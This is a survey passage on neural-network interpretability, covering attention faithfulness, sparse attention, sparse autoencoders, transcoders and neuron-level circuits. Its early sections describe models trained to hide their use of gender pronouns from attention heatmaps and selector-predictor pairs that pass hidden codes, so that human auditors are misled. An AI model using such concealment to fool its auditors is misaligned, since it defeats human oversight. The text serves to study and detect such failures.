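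The table gives accuracy and attention mass in percent. The penalty is set at $\lambda = 0.1$, and the BERT results use the average over heads. The second column is the accuracy of models trained with the impermissible words deleted or anonymised. In the gender task, pronouns alone determine the label. In the sentiment task, each film review comes with an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, and the whole review is impermissible.

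| Task and model | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary training: accuracy, mass | With penalty: accuracy, mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4, 50.3 | 96.4, 0.08 |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0 | 97.2, 13.9 | 97.2, 0.01 |
| Gender, word embeddings only | 66.8 | 100, 99.2 | 99.4, 3.4 |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3 | 100, 96.8 | 100, under 0.000001 |
| Sentiment, BiLSTM | 49.1 | 76.9, 77.7 | 60.6, 0.04 |
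| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4 | 90.8, 59.0 | 90.9, under 0.01 |

The gender task is the clearest case, because no model could get near 100 percent accuracy without using the pronouns. Concealment sometimes lowered accuracy, though. The BiLSTM lost 16 points on the sentiment task, perhaps because it was too small to learn both classification and concealment.

Three graduate students looked at heatmaps from the occupation BiLSTMs, 50 for each kind of attention, and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They thought it had for 66 percent of predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the penalty. They also rated how well the highlights captured the real factors, giving ordinary attention 3.00 out of 4 and the penalised version 2.67. Heatmaps from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's scored 1.00, since they mostly highlighted one uninformative word. The penalised model's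 heatmaps were more convincing than the adversary's because they still highlighted words like "medicine". But the study doesn't show that gender actually influenced 66 percent of the ordinary model's predictions. Gender words raised accuracy by only about 3 points, so those words may have decided few cases.

To find out how the simpler models kept using the pronouns despite the penalty, Pruthi and colleagues also set the pronouns' attention weights to exactly zero after training. The BiLSTM still classified over 99 percent of the gender examples correctly, so it had moved the information into neighbouring hidden states. The model with only word embeddings, which cannot move information between positions, fell to about 50 percent. Its pronoun vectors had grown longer during training, which offset their small weights. Norm-weighted attention would reveal the longer vectors, but not the information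 the BiLSTM had moved, because the pronoun's own position no longer contributes anything.

In English-to-German translation, the penalty reduced attention on the matching source words from 20.6 to 7.0 percent, while the BLEU score fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. On simpler tasks such as reversing a sequence, some penalised models attended one or two positions away from the right word, while others, differing only in random seed, put all their attention on the first hidden state. An auditor reading an attention heatmap therefore needs to know what the model was trained to optimise.

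### Tying hidden states to their words

If information leaks between positions, one remedy is to limit the leak. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, argue that a classifier has no reason to preserve each word's information at that word's position. Their "tying" penalty gives it one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert_2^2$$

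Here $e_t$ is the word's embedding (its vector before the model adds any context), $T$ is the number of words, and $\delta$ sets the strength. In another version, the model also learns to use context to guess words that have been hidden at random.

The researchers then shuffled the trained attention weights, as Jain and Wallace had done. The table gives the F1 score in percent with the original weights, followed by the points lost after shuffling. All the models are BiLSTMs with additive attention.

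| Dataset | Ordinary training | Tying | Guessing hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2, −5.0 | 83.5, −18.0 | 82.8, −15.6 |
| IMDB | 88.3, −13.4 | 87.1, −43.3 | 87.5, −26.5 |
| AG News | 95.9, −3.9 | 95.0, −14.6 | 95.2, −6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9, −14.1 | 91.4, −43.2 | 91.5, −66.0 |
| Anemia | 92.4, −22.4 | 91.3, −27.6 | 89.7, −37.7 |

These drops in F1 can exaggerate the loss of accuracy, because a model that labels every review negative has an F1 score of 0 but is right half the time on balanced data. On every dataset, shuffling still lowered F1 more after tying than before, and tying itself lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points.

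To see why, Tutek and Šnajder passed each hidden state through the output layer separately. On AG News, the hidden states gave the model's answer an average probability of 0.89 after ordinary training and 0.62 after tying. In the ordinary model, almost any position could produce the answer, so it hardly mattered which one received the attention weight.

However, preserving the word in the hidden state is not enough to make a model sensitive to shuffling. Adding the embedding to the hidden state kept more information about the word than tying did on most datasets. But the researchers report that this model behaved much like one that appends the embedding, which on four of the five datasets was about as insensitive to shuffling as the ordinary model. A hidden state can contain both its own word and the classification of the whole text, and tying probably works because it also leaves less room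 for the classification.

Sensitivity to shuffling shows that the output depends on where the weights fall, but it doesn't show that they fall on the words the model used. Tutek and Šnajder call their method "by no means foolproof". The method may also help less in deeper networks. With three recurrent layers instead of one, the drop for the tied model on IMDB shrank from 43.3 to 21.3 points, and the drop for the ordinary model from 13.4 to 1.4.

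### Scaling attention by word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, leave the hidden states alone and give each word in the vocabulary a learned score $s_x$, which is the same in every context. The model then averages with

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_{x_i}\, h_i$$

In the simplest version, each word has one learned number, and its score $s_x$ is the sum of the elements of its embedding multiplied by that number. Suppose "the" has an attention weight $\alpha$ of 0.4 and a score of 0.1, while "awful" has a weight of 0.2 and a score of 3. Multiplying weight by score gives combined weights of 0.04 for "the" and 0.6 for "awful". A heatmap of $\alpha$ alone would wrongly rank "the" above "awful".

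They tested this by deleting words from the text rather than shuffling weights. The results below are for additive attention, averaged over five datasets and five encoders.

| Ranking of words | Decisions flipped by deleting the top word | Share of words deleted before a flip |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, without scaling | 8.4% | 44% |
| Attention, with scaling | 7.3% | 39% |
| Attention times gradient, without scaling | 11.7% | 32% |
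| Attention times gradient, with scaling | 14.0% | 17% |

Attention times gradient got most of the benefit, while the top word by raw attention became slightly less decisive. This is because, for a linear output score with weights $\theta$, attention times gradient is $\alpha_i s_{x_i}\, \theta \cdot h_i$, which includes the new word score $s_{x_i}$ that raw attention leaves out.

The scaled model's predictions may also simply be easier to change. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that, in most cases, scaling also reduced the number of deletions needed to change a prediction when words were ranked by gradients or by word removal. The scaled model could depend on fewer words, or its predictions could be less stable no matter which words one deletes. Deleting words in random order from both models' inputs would help distinguish these possibilities.

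### Teaching attention to agree with people

Researchers can also train attention directly on words that people have marked. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) did this in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, for models that classify one party's attitude towards another or effect on them. They penalised divergence between the model's attention and the marked words, and accuracy or F-score rose by 5 to 8 points.

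The researchers tested faithfulness by finding the word whose removal most reduced the model's confidence, then counting how many words a person would have to read down the attention ranking to reach it. On a dataset of helpful and harmful effects, the count for correct predictions fell from 8.5 words to 2.0 after attention was trained. On a dataset of opinions in news stories, it was still 17 words after training, and the words ranked above the decisive one held 69 percent of the attention. Crowdworkers still preferred the trained heatmaps on this second dataset, 34.7 percent of the time against 18.0 percent for the untrained ones, so training had made the heatmaps more plausible without making them faithful. The researchers suspect that the marked passages in this dataset were too long and included words the model didn't need.

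### Attention with exact zeros

Softmax gives every word some weight, so a heatmap never rules a word out. Sparsemax replaces it with the closest valid set of weights to the scores $z$:

$$p = \underset{p \ge 0,\ \sum_j p_j = 1}{\arg\min}\ \lVert p - z \rVert_2^2, \qquad p_j = \max(0,\ z_j - \tau)$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the value that makes the weights add up to 1. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, $\tau$ is 0.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax would give about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08.

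Entmax covers the range between the two. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) gives its general form, here with $a$ for the setting that controls sparsity:

$$p_j = \max\big(0,\ (a-1)z_j - \tau\big)^{1/(a-1)}$$

As $a$ approaches 1, entmax becomes softmax, and at $a = 2$ it is sparsemax. At $a = 1.5$, the same three scores give weights of about 0.67, 0.33 and 0. A cruder option is to keep only the $k$ highest scores. Entmax weights change smoothly as the scores change, but *AdaSplash-2* (2026) points out that the set of $k$ highest scores changes abruptly when scores cross, which can make training unstable.

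In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) compared softmax and sparsemax attention on three text classification tasks. They estimated the importance of hidden states and words using gradients and leave-one-out, then measured how well attention agreed with these estimates using Kendall's τ. In BiLSTMs, agreement for hidden states rose from 0.49–0.80 under softmax to 0.97–0.99 under sparsemax. Agreement for words was 0.17–0.36 under softmax and 0.23–0.45 under sparsemax.

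Much of the near-perfect agreement with hidden states is automatic. A hidden state with zero weight has no effect on the output, so its measured importance is also zero. Suppose 5 of 179 positions have nonzero weights. Attention then correctly ranks each of those 5 above each of the other 174. Even if it ranked the 5 in reverse order of importance, Kendall's τ would be 860/880, or about 0.98.

The weak agreement between attention and words is the more informative result, because sparsemax can narrow the average to a few hidden states that can each still summarise the whole text. Meister and colleagues measured how widely influence on a hidden state was spread across words, from 0 if one word had all the influence to 1 if all words had equal influence. On IMDB, the BiLSTM scored 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. They also found that agreement between attention and words fell on IMDB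 as they made attention sparser, and suggest that sparsity may encourage a model to spread information across positions. However, their sparsemax results for words are mixed, with one BiLSTM correlation rising from 0.25 to 0.45, so they do not show that sparsity always makes attention less faithful.

### Sparse attention in large language models

Many recent language models use sparse attention to save computation. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, note that this works only if the model keeps the evidence each query needs. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small component called an indexer scores all earlier tokens, and the main attention reads only the selected ones.

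An indexer's choices may only partly explain a model's output. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test in which one line of a long prompt contained the answer to a question. In one layer, the indexer selected 58 percent of that line's tokens, compared with an average of 22 percent across lines. In two examples from *LISA* (2026), though, the selected tokens were mostly recent ones, with some punctuation and attention sinks. If the indexer leaves a token out, the layer can't read that position directly for that query, but the token's information may still arrive through a later position that read it in an earlier layer.

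Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made attention sparse specifically to make models easier to interpret. They took trained language models and gave each attention edge, meaning each connection from one position to another within a head, a random on-off gate:

$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad y_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

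The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the match between query $q_i$ and key $k_j$ into the probability that the gate is open, and $v_j$ is the value vector. Further training minimised the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a chosen limit. GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its attention edges, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44 percent, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

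The gates act after softmax, so a head can output nothing without needing an attention sink. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token fell to about zero from layer 5 onward.

Draye and colleagues then looked for the fewest heads that preserved 90 percent of a model's preference for the right answer. To copy a sequence of letters, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before the extra training and 9 after. Across their tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. Part of the drop in edges follows from the training, since a circuit can't include edges the model no longer uses.

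These smaller circuits describe the new, sparse model. On two standard tasks, only 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads were the same in the sparse and original GPT-2. For individual edges within matching heads, the overlap was 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly paired heads. Draye and colleagues expected this and say their goal is to reorganise the computation rather than preserve it. Anyone relying on the simpler circuit therefore has to use the sparse model. This is a real drawback, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the need to fine-tune a trained language model as the method's main limitation.

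### Choosing words before predicting

A stricter approach is to apply the zeros to the input itself. In a select-then-predict model, a selector $g$ reads the full text $x$ and marks each word 1 or 0, and a predictor $f$ sees only the words marked 1:

$$m = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(m \odot x), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \text{error}(\hat y, y) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The last term keeps the selection short. If the selection stays the same, changing any unselected word does not change the output. Attention over hidden states can't guarantee this. However, the guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector processes the whole input, and its choice of words can itself carry information.

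Suppose the selector picks "the" from every negative review and "film" from every positive one. The predictor soon learns that "the" means negative, and together they reach perfect accuracy with one word per review, though the highlighted word explains nothing. This works because a two-class answer needs only one bit, which a choice between two ordinary words can carry. The loss doesn't penalize this code any more than an honest selection of the same length.

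One way to detect such a code is to train a new classifier on the same words, but taken from reviews without using the selector. "The" appears in reviews of both kinds, so the new classifier would do no better than chance. Fixing the selector before training the predictor prevents the two from developing a code together. For example, the selector can take the words with the highest attention weights in an already trained classifier. The selection can still reveal that classifier's prediction, however.

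A leak is harder to spot when the selected words look like good evidence. One biography in the data of Pruthi and colleagues reads "Ms. X practices medicine and specializes in urological surgery". A selector could pick "medicine" when the title is "Ms.", which leads the predictor to answer "physician", and "surgery" when it is "Mr.", which leads it to answer "surgeon". The predictor would use only the selected word, but gender would decide the answer. Changing "Ms." to "Mr." and checking whether the selected word changes would reveal the leak.

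## Sparse features learned from a trained network

Training a model to attend sparsely changes the model, whereas a sparse autoencoder or transcoder leaves the model unchanged and applies the sparsity penalty to a second network that describes it. The penalty can therefore simplify the description without simplifying the model.

### Superposition

Researchers built these tools because individual neurons, the hidden units of a network's MLPs, seemed hard to interpret. In the best-known example, a neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

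For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two directions is then −0.5. When one feature is active with strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1. Reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU (a function that turns negative numbers into zero) removes. When two features are active together at that strength, the reading for each falls to 0.5, so the arrangement works well only if features are rarely active at the same time. Each neuron helps represent at least two of the three features, so its activation alone doesn't show which of them is present.

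### How the second network learns

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. It takes an activation vector $x$, computes a much longer list of feature activations $f$, and uses them to rebuild $x$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}f + b, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The loss is the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the features. A person or another language model then names a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly.

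A transcoder has the same structure, but $x$ is the input to an MLP and the target is the MLP's output $y$, so the first term becomes $\lVert y-\hat y\rVert_2^2$. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) calls the move from sparse autoencoders to transcoders a more radical change than he had appreciated. A sparse autoencoder describes what a model's activations contain, whereas a transcoder describes a computation, and it can match the MLP's output while computing it differently.

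Cross-layer transcoders extend this idea. A feature that reads from layer $l'$ can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write the reconstruction for layer $l$ as

$$\hat y^{(l)} = \sum_{l'\le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l'\to l}\, f^{(l')}$$

When transcoders replace the MLPs and the attention weights are held fixed, features affect one another linearly. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the output and the reconstruction errors, and its edges show how much each node adds to another.

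### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes features look weaker than they are. Suppose a feature has a true strength $a$, and the autoencoder reports $z$. If the feature's direction has length 1 and doesn't overlap with any other, the loss for that feature is

$$(a-z)^2+\lambda z$$

Setting the derivative $-2(a-z)+\lambda$ to zero gives $z=a-\lambda/2$. With $a=1$ and $\lambda=0.4$, the feature's value is 0.8. The total loss there is 0.36 (0.04 from error and 0.32 from the penalty), compared with 0.4 at the true value of 1. The penalty lowers every active feature by the same 0.2, so a feature with a true strength of 0.3 gets a value of 0.1, and any feature with a true strength below 0.2 becomes 0. This changes the features' relative sizes as well as their overall scale.

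Three later designs avoid this. Gated autoencoders determine which features are active separately from how strong they are, so the penalty can limit the number of active features without reducing their strengths. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold and passes values above it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 1 stays at 1 and a value of 0.3 becomes 0. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and needs no penalty.

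A dictionary's design also affects how much of the model's activity it can reproduce. Zhuo and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, with 32,768 features in each of its 36 layers. For each token, their own method, Cross-Layer TopK, pools the features of all layers and keeps the 360 with the highest scores, whereas Per-Layer TopK keeps ten in every layer. The table shows the share of variance that the reconstruction misses, averaged over layers, and the share of features that had stopped activating.

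| Design | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Inactive features |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% |

JumpReLU did worst even though it used the most active features. Its penalty fades as the number of active features approaches the target, so training stalled with the number still above the target. TopK fixes the number of active features, but like the other designs it still rewards descriptions that use few features.

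### Absorption

That reward can leave a feature inactive on some texts that its name seems to cover. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as two directions at right angles, $u_1$ and $u_2$, each of length 1. A text about a cat activates $u_1$, and a text about a dog activates both, giving $u_1+u_2$. An accurate description of the dog text needs two active features.

The autoencoder can represent the dog text with one active feature instead of two by giving its "dog" feature the direction $u_1+u_2$. It must then keep the "animal" feature inactive on dogs, which it can do by reading that feature along $u_1-u_2$. This reading is 1 for the cat text and 0 for the dog text, and the autoencoder still reconstructs both texts perfectly. Researchers call this feature absorption because the specific feature absorbs the general one.

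Fixing shrinkage doesn't remove this incentive. Under an L1 penalty with directions of length 1, the combined feature needs a strength of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, while the separate features need a total of 2. A penalty on the number of active features favours absorption even more, because the combined feature counts as 1 and the separate features count as 2. TopK has no penalty to lower, but absorption frees one of its $k$ places for another feature that can reduce the error.

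People naming the general feature would see cats, horses and birds among its strongest examples and call it "animal". If they ablated it on a text about dogs, nothing would change, and they might conclude that the model doesn't use the fact that dogs are animals. The model does represent that fact, but the autoencoder encodes it in a different feature.

### The right output from the wrong mechanism

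Olah's toy model shows a transcoder inventing a mechanism that the original layer doesn't have. The layer computes the absolute value of each input number, using two neurons per number:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i) = |x_i|$$

Each input number is either zero or drawn at random between −1 and 1. Trained on such data, a transcoder learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$, appear repeatedly. When it made up 5 percent of the training data, the transcoder learned an additional feature of the form

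$$y \mathrel{+}= p\cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(c\,p\cdot x-b)$$

This feature responds to $p$ and outputs $p$, so the transcoder needs only one active feature for this input instead of one for each of its three nonzero numbers. The three ordinary features shifted so that they no longer responded to $p$. But the original layer treats $p$ like any other input, so the feature wrongly suggests that the layer memorized $p$.

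With $c=1$ and $b=2$, the feature's value on the repeated input $p$ is 3 − 2 = 1, which gives the same correct output as the layer, (1, 1, 1, 0, …). The two mechanisms differ on a nearby input. If the first input number rises to 1.1, the layer outputs 1.1, 1 and 1 for the first three numbers, while the feature outputs 1.1 for all three.

Olah found that memorisation features form only when repetition and sparsity pressure are both present, and that the product of the two controls how strongly they form. Web text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, so real transcoders probably meet these conditions often. A language model may also have memorised such a passage itself, in which case a memorisation feature would be faithful. The feature's existence alone doesn't show whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

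One possible remedy uses the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that shows how much each output changes with each input. At $p$, each of the layer's first three outputs depends only on its own input, while the memorisation feature makes each of them depend on all three inputs. Olah therefore added a penalty for the difference:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2$$

The memorisation feature disappeared, but the features for the three affected numbers stayed slightly distorted. The penalty has a loophole, because barely active features with large weights can produce the right slopes with little reduction in sparsity. Matching the Jacobian exactly may also be undesirable, because if a layer uses superposition, its Jacobian includes small side effects of overlapping features that a readable description should leave out.

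Olah presents all this with low confidence, as preliminary results. He also argues that ordinary transcoders can't differ too much from the model's own computation, because each one has to match the model's real values after a single layer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms would have to be nearly the same if their memory matched after every operation.

### Several steps rewritten as one

Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, because a feature in an early layer can write the output of a later layer directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, shows the result in a small model whose circuit the researchers knew because they had set the weights by hand. The model takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes

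$$(a \text{ XOR } b)\ \text{AND}\ (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons, one for each way in which a pair can differ, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1)$. The second layer has a single neuron that adds up their outputs and subtracts 1. It is active only when both pairs differ.

A faithful description of such a case has three active features, with one for each pair of inputs in the first layer and one for the final answer in the second. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce the outputs of both layers with only one active feature. Only four combinations of inputs make the whole expression true, so the transcoder can use a separate first-layer feature for each combination, and that feature can write the outputs of both layers.

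The trained transcoder learned a lookup table of this kind. It used eight features in the first layer and none in the second, and it reconstructed every output perfectly. It computes the final answer straight from the inputs, whereas the original model's second layer uses the first layer's results, and cutting that connection destroys the answer. Transcoders trained separately for each layer can't write to later layers, and they did recover the second step.

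Penalties that take the size of the decoder vectors into account can still favor one feature that writes to several layers over a separate feature for each layer. A common version multiplies each feature's activation by the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{1+1+1+1}=2$, so the penalty is twice the feature's activation. Four separate features with the same activation would have a total penalty of four times that activation. Penalizing each layer's vector separately would remove this difference, although a single feature could still replace several in a count of active features.

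Zhuo and colleagues observed a related pattern in Qwen3-8B-Base. Their method assigned an average of 13.8 active features to layer 3, which was easy to reconstruct, and only 0.9 to the last layer. They attribute this to early features being able to write to later layers with little penalty. Some of those features may be correct, since a model can build up one feature over several layers. The allocation is a reason to suspect that the transcoder has skipped steps, but it doesn't identify which ones.

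In a real model, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders can give quite different explanations of the same prediction. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma-2-2B correctly predicts "sell". With per-layer transcoders, the prediction seemed to combine features for words about selling with general features for present-tense verbs. With a cross-layer transcoder, it appeared to be a lookup from features in the first two layers. Weakening the present-tense features made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect with an invented licence. This favours the first explanation, but nobody knows the true circuit, so the evidence is much less conclusive than for the Boolean model.

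### What the reconstruction leaves out

A direct way to test a dictionary is to replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time reduced a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit requires replacements in several layers at once, which can make the predictions even worse.

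The usual way of reporting this loss made it look smaller. Suppose a model's prediction loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the reconstruction and 10 with the activations set to zero. The reconstruction recovers (10 − 2.2) / (10 − 2.0), or 97.5 percent, of the difference. But zeroing the activations sets a very low baseline, and a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 can undo a large share of a good language model's training. Leo Gao, who has worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, agreed in a reply that the zero baseline gives misleadingly large numbers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also found the concern reasonable, but pointed out that the right conversion from loss to computing power is hard to find.

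These estimates are for autoencoders from 2024. Designs have improved since, but the best transcoder in a 2026 comparison by Zhuo and colleagues still left 27 percent of the variance unexplained. With ten features in every layer, the error was under 4 percent in the last layer but over 40 percent in layers 15 to 19, where much of a model's intermediate processing takes place. Some of the unexplained variance may have no effect on the model's behaviour, but we can't assume that all of it is harmless.

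The reconstruction error is partly systematic. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed a model's predictions more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Engels and colleagues later found that a linear map could predict about half of the error vector from the original activation, so the dictionary could in principle have captured some of the error's structure. Attribution graphs put all of the error into error nodes, which have no labels and no traced causes.

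Better dictionaries shrink these error nodes. Zhuo and colleagues report that their method's lower error led to higher completeness scores, which measure how much of the graph's influence runs through features rather than errors. This makes the graph less vague but not necessarily more faithful. In the Boolean model, the cross-layer transcoder had no error, so the error nodes in its graph would have been empty, but the graph would still have left out the second step.

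### Readable features from a random network

The readability of the features is weak evidence too. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability as those from trained transformers.

A network with random weights still turns different words into different vectors and mixes in information from neighbouring words. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for a particular word or phrase, and the name a person gives that feature may be accurate. But the structure comes from the text, because the network has learned nothing. A readable feature is evidence about training only if a random version of the same network doesn't yield features that are just as good.

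The comparison means that well-labelled features can't establish that an autoencoder has found the model's own units. It doesn't show that features from trained networks are meaningless, because scores based on short descriptions may not distinguish a feature for the word "bank" from one for financial risk, which a random network would be unlikely to represent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also lists instability across random seeds among the known problems, so two autoencoders trained on the same model may produce different features.

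### Circuits made of plain neurons

Shrinkage, absorption and reconstruction error all come from the autoencoder, so one remedy is to do without it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the same ICML conference, compares circuits made of autoencoder features with circuits made of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose the right verb form, for instance "does" rather than "do" after "The athlete that the managers like".

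They ablated everything outside a circuit by setting it to its average, and measured the model's remaining preference $m$ for the right verb. With $C$ for the circuit, $M$ for the full model and $\varnothing$ for the model with every candidate part ablated, the score is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

If these preferences are 3.8, 4 and 0, the score is 0.95. Arora and colleagues call this score faithfulness, but it measures only whether the circuit is sufficient for one behaviour. They also ablated only the circuit, which should remove the preference.

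About 200 neurons, out of some 459,000 in the model's MLPs, gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits of autoencoder features were about equally small. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons' activations. Switching to activations was enough to make the circuits about 100 times smaller, probably because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with neurons during training. The output vector mixes all the neurons together, and nothing similar encourages features to align with its coordinates.

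When neurons were ranked by integrated gradients, the autoencoder features still had a slight advantage. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by ranking neurons with RelP instead, a form of relevance propagation that treats each nonlinear operation as linear around the current input. They used this approximation only to choose the neurons and ran the final tests on the original model. The comparison was also fairly favourable to the autoencoders, because a circuit could include the whole reconstruction error as one of its parts.

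The verb task is narrow, with four sentence templates and 40 test pairs for each. A small circuit for choosing between two verb forms reveals little about how a model writes an argument. A small circuit can also be hard to interpret. If 200 neurons each did several unrelated things, researchers would know where the computation happens but not what it is.

Later studies in 2026 therefore looked at what individual neurons do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that adds the name "John" both in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and in one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron seems to mix unrelated subjects when judged by the texts that activate it, but it has a single effect on the output. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts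 at the same time.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. Ablating the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each run raised the prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. As Bushnaq warned, though, a small percentage of the loss can correspond to a large amount of training. Written descriptions of neurons distinguished texts that activated them from random texts with 95 percent accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, but the descriptions also predicted strong activations well enough to undo 73 percent of the repairable damage from ablating a neuron.

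In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of that study, goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the famous mixed neurons. He argues that the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape common to both. He treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate poles, and estimates that about 90 percent of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. He offers this as a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as a single job and how many weak activations are included.

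Critics quoted in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) were unconvinced by the post. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's inner workings.

The evidence about neurons doesn't rule out superposition. Overlapping features work best when they are rarely active together, so superposition would often produce neurons that contribute only one concept at a time. Shone and Dunlap's result still weakens the practical argument that one must always separate the features in a model's neurons before interpreting them. If the context shows which of several concepts a neuron is contributing, a separate dictionary may distort the interpretation more than it clarifies it.

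### Evidence from changing features

Changing a learned feature in the original model often has the effect one would expect from its name, which is a better argument for such features than their readability. In 2025 Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their attribution graph showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

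The explanation could have failed this test. If the model had linked Dallas directly to Austin without using the state, replacing Texas with California partway through the computation should not have produced Sacramento. The experiment also intervenes on the original model, so its result doesn't depend on how well the transcoder would perform as a replacement.

Arora and colleagues found a similar intermediate step in Llama 3.1 8B by examining neurons. Small groups of neurons mapped a city to its state, and changing them changed the model's answer. The step is therefore unlikely to be just an artifact of training cross-layer transcoders. The result also shows that learned features aren't the only way to find and alter such a step.

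Intervening on a feature tests its effect more directly than it tests the feature's role in an ordinary run. A strong enough intervention may activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as in the disc example of Grant and colleagues. Even a realistic intervention shows only that the model can respond to the feature in this way. To support the whole graph, researchers also have to check that the feature is active when the explanation needs it to be and that blocking the proposed path removes the feature's effect.

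Some features are more useful than others for changing a model's behaviour. A study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model. Arora and colleagues note that methods trained with labelled examples often outperform sparse dictionaries in practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that plain neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

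### From full explanations to narrower tools

Anthropic developed many of the methods described here, but complete decomposition is no longer its interpretability team's main goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had spent the past year moving towards work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the team wants ways to monitor activations now and to investigate why a model misbehaved.

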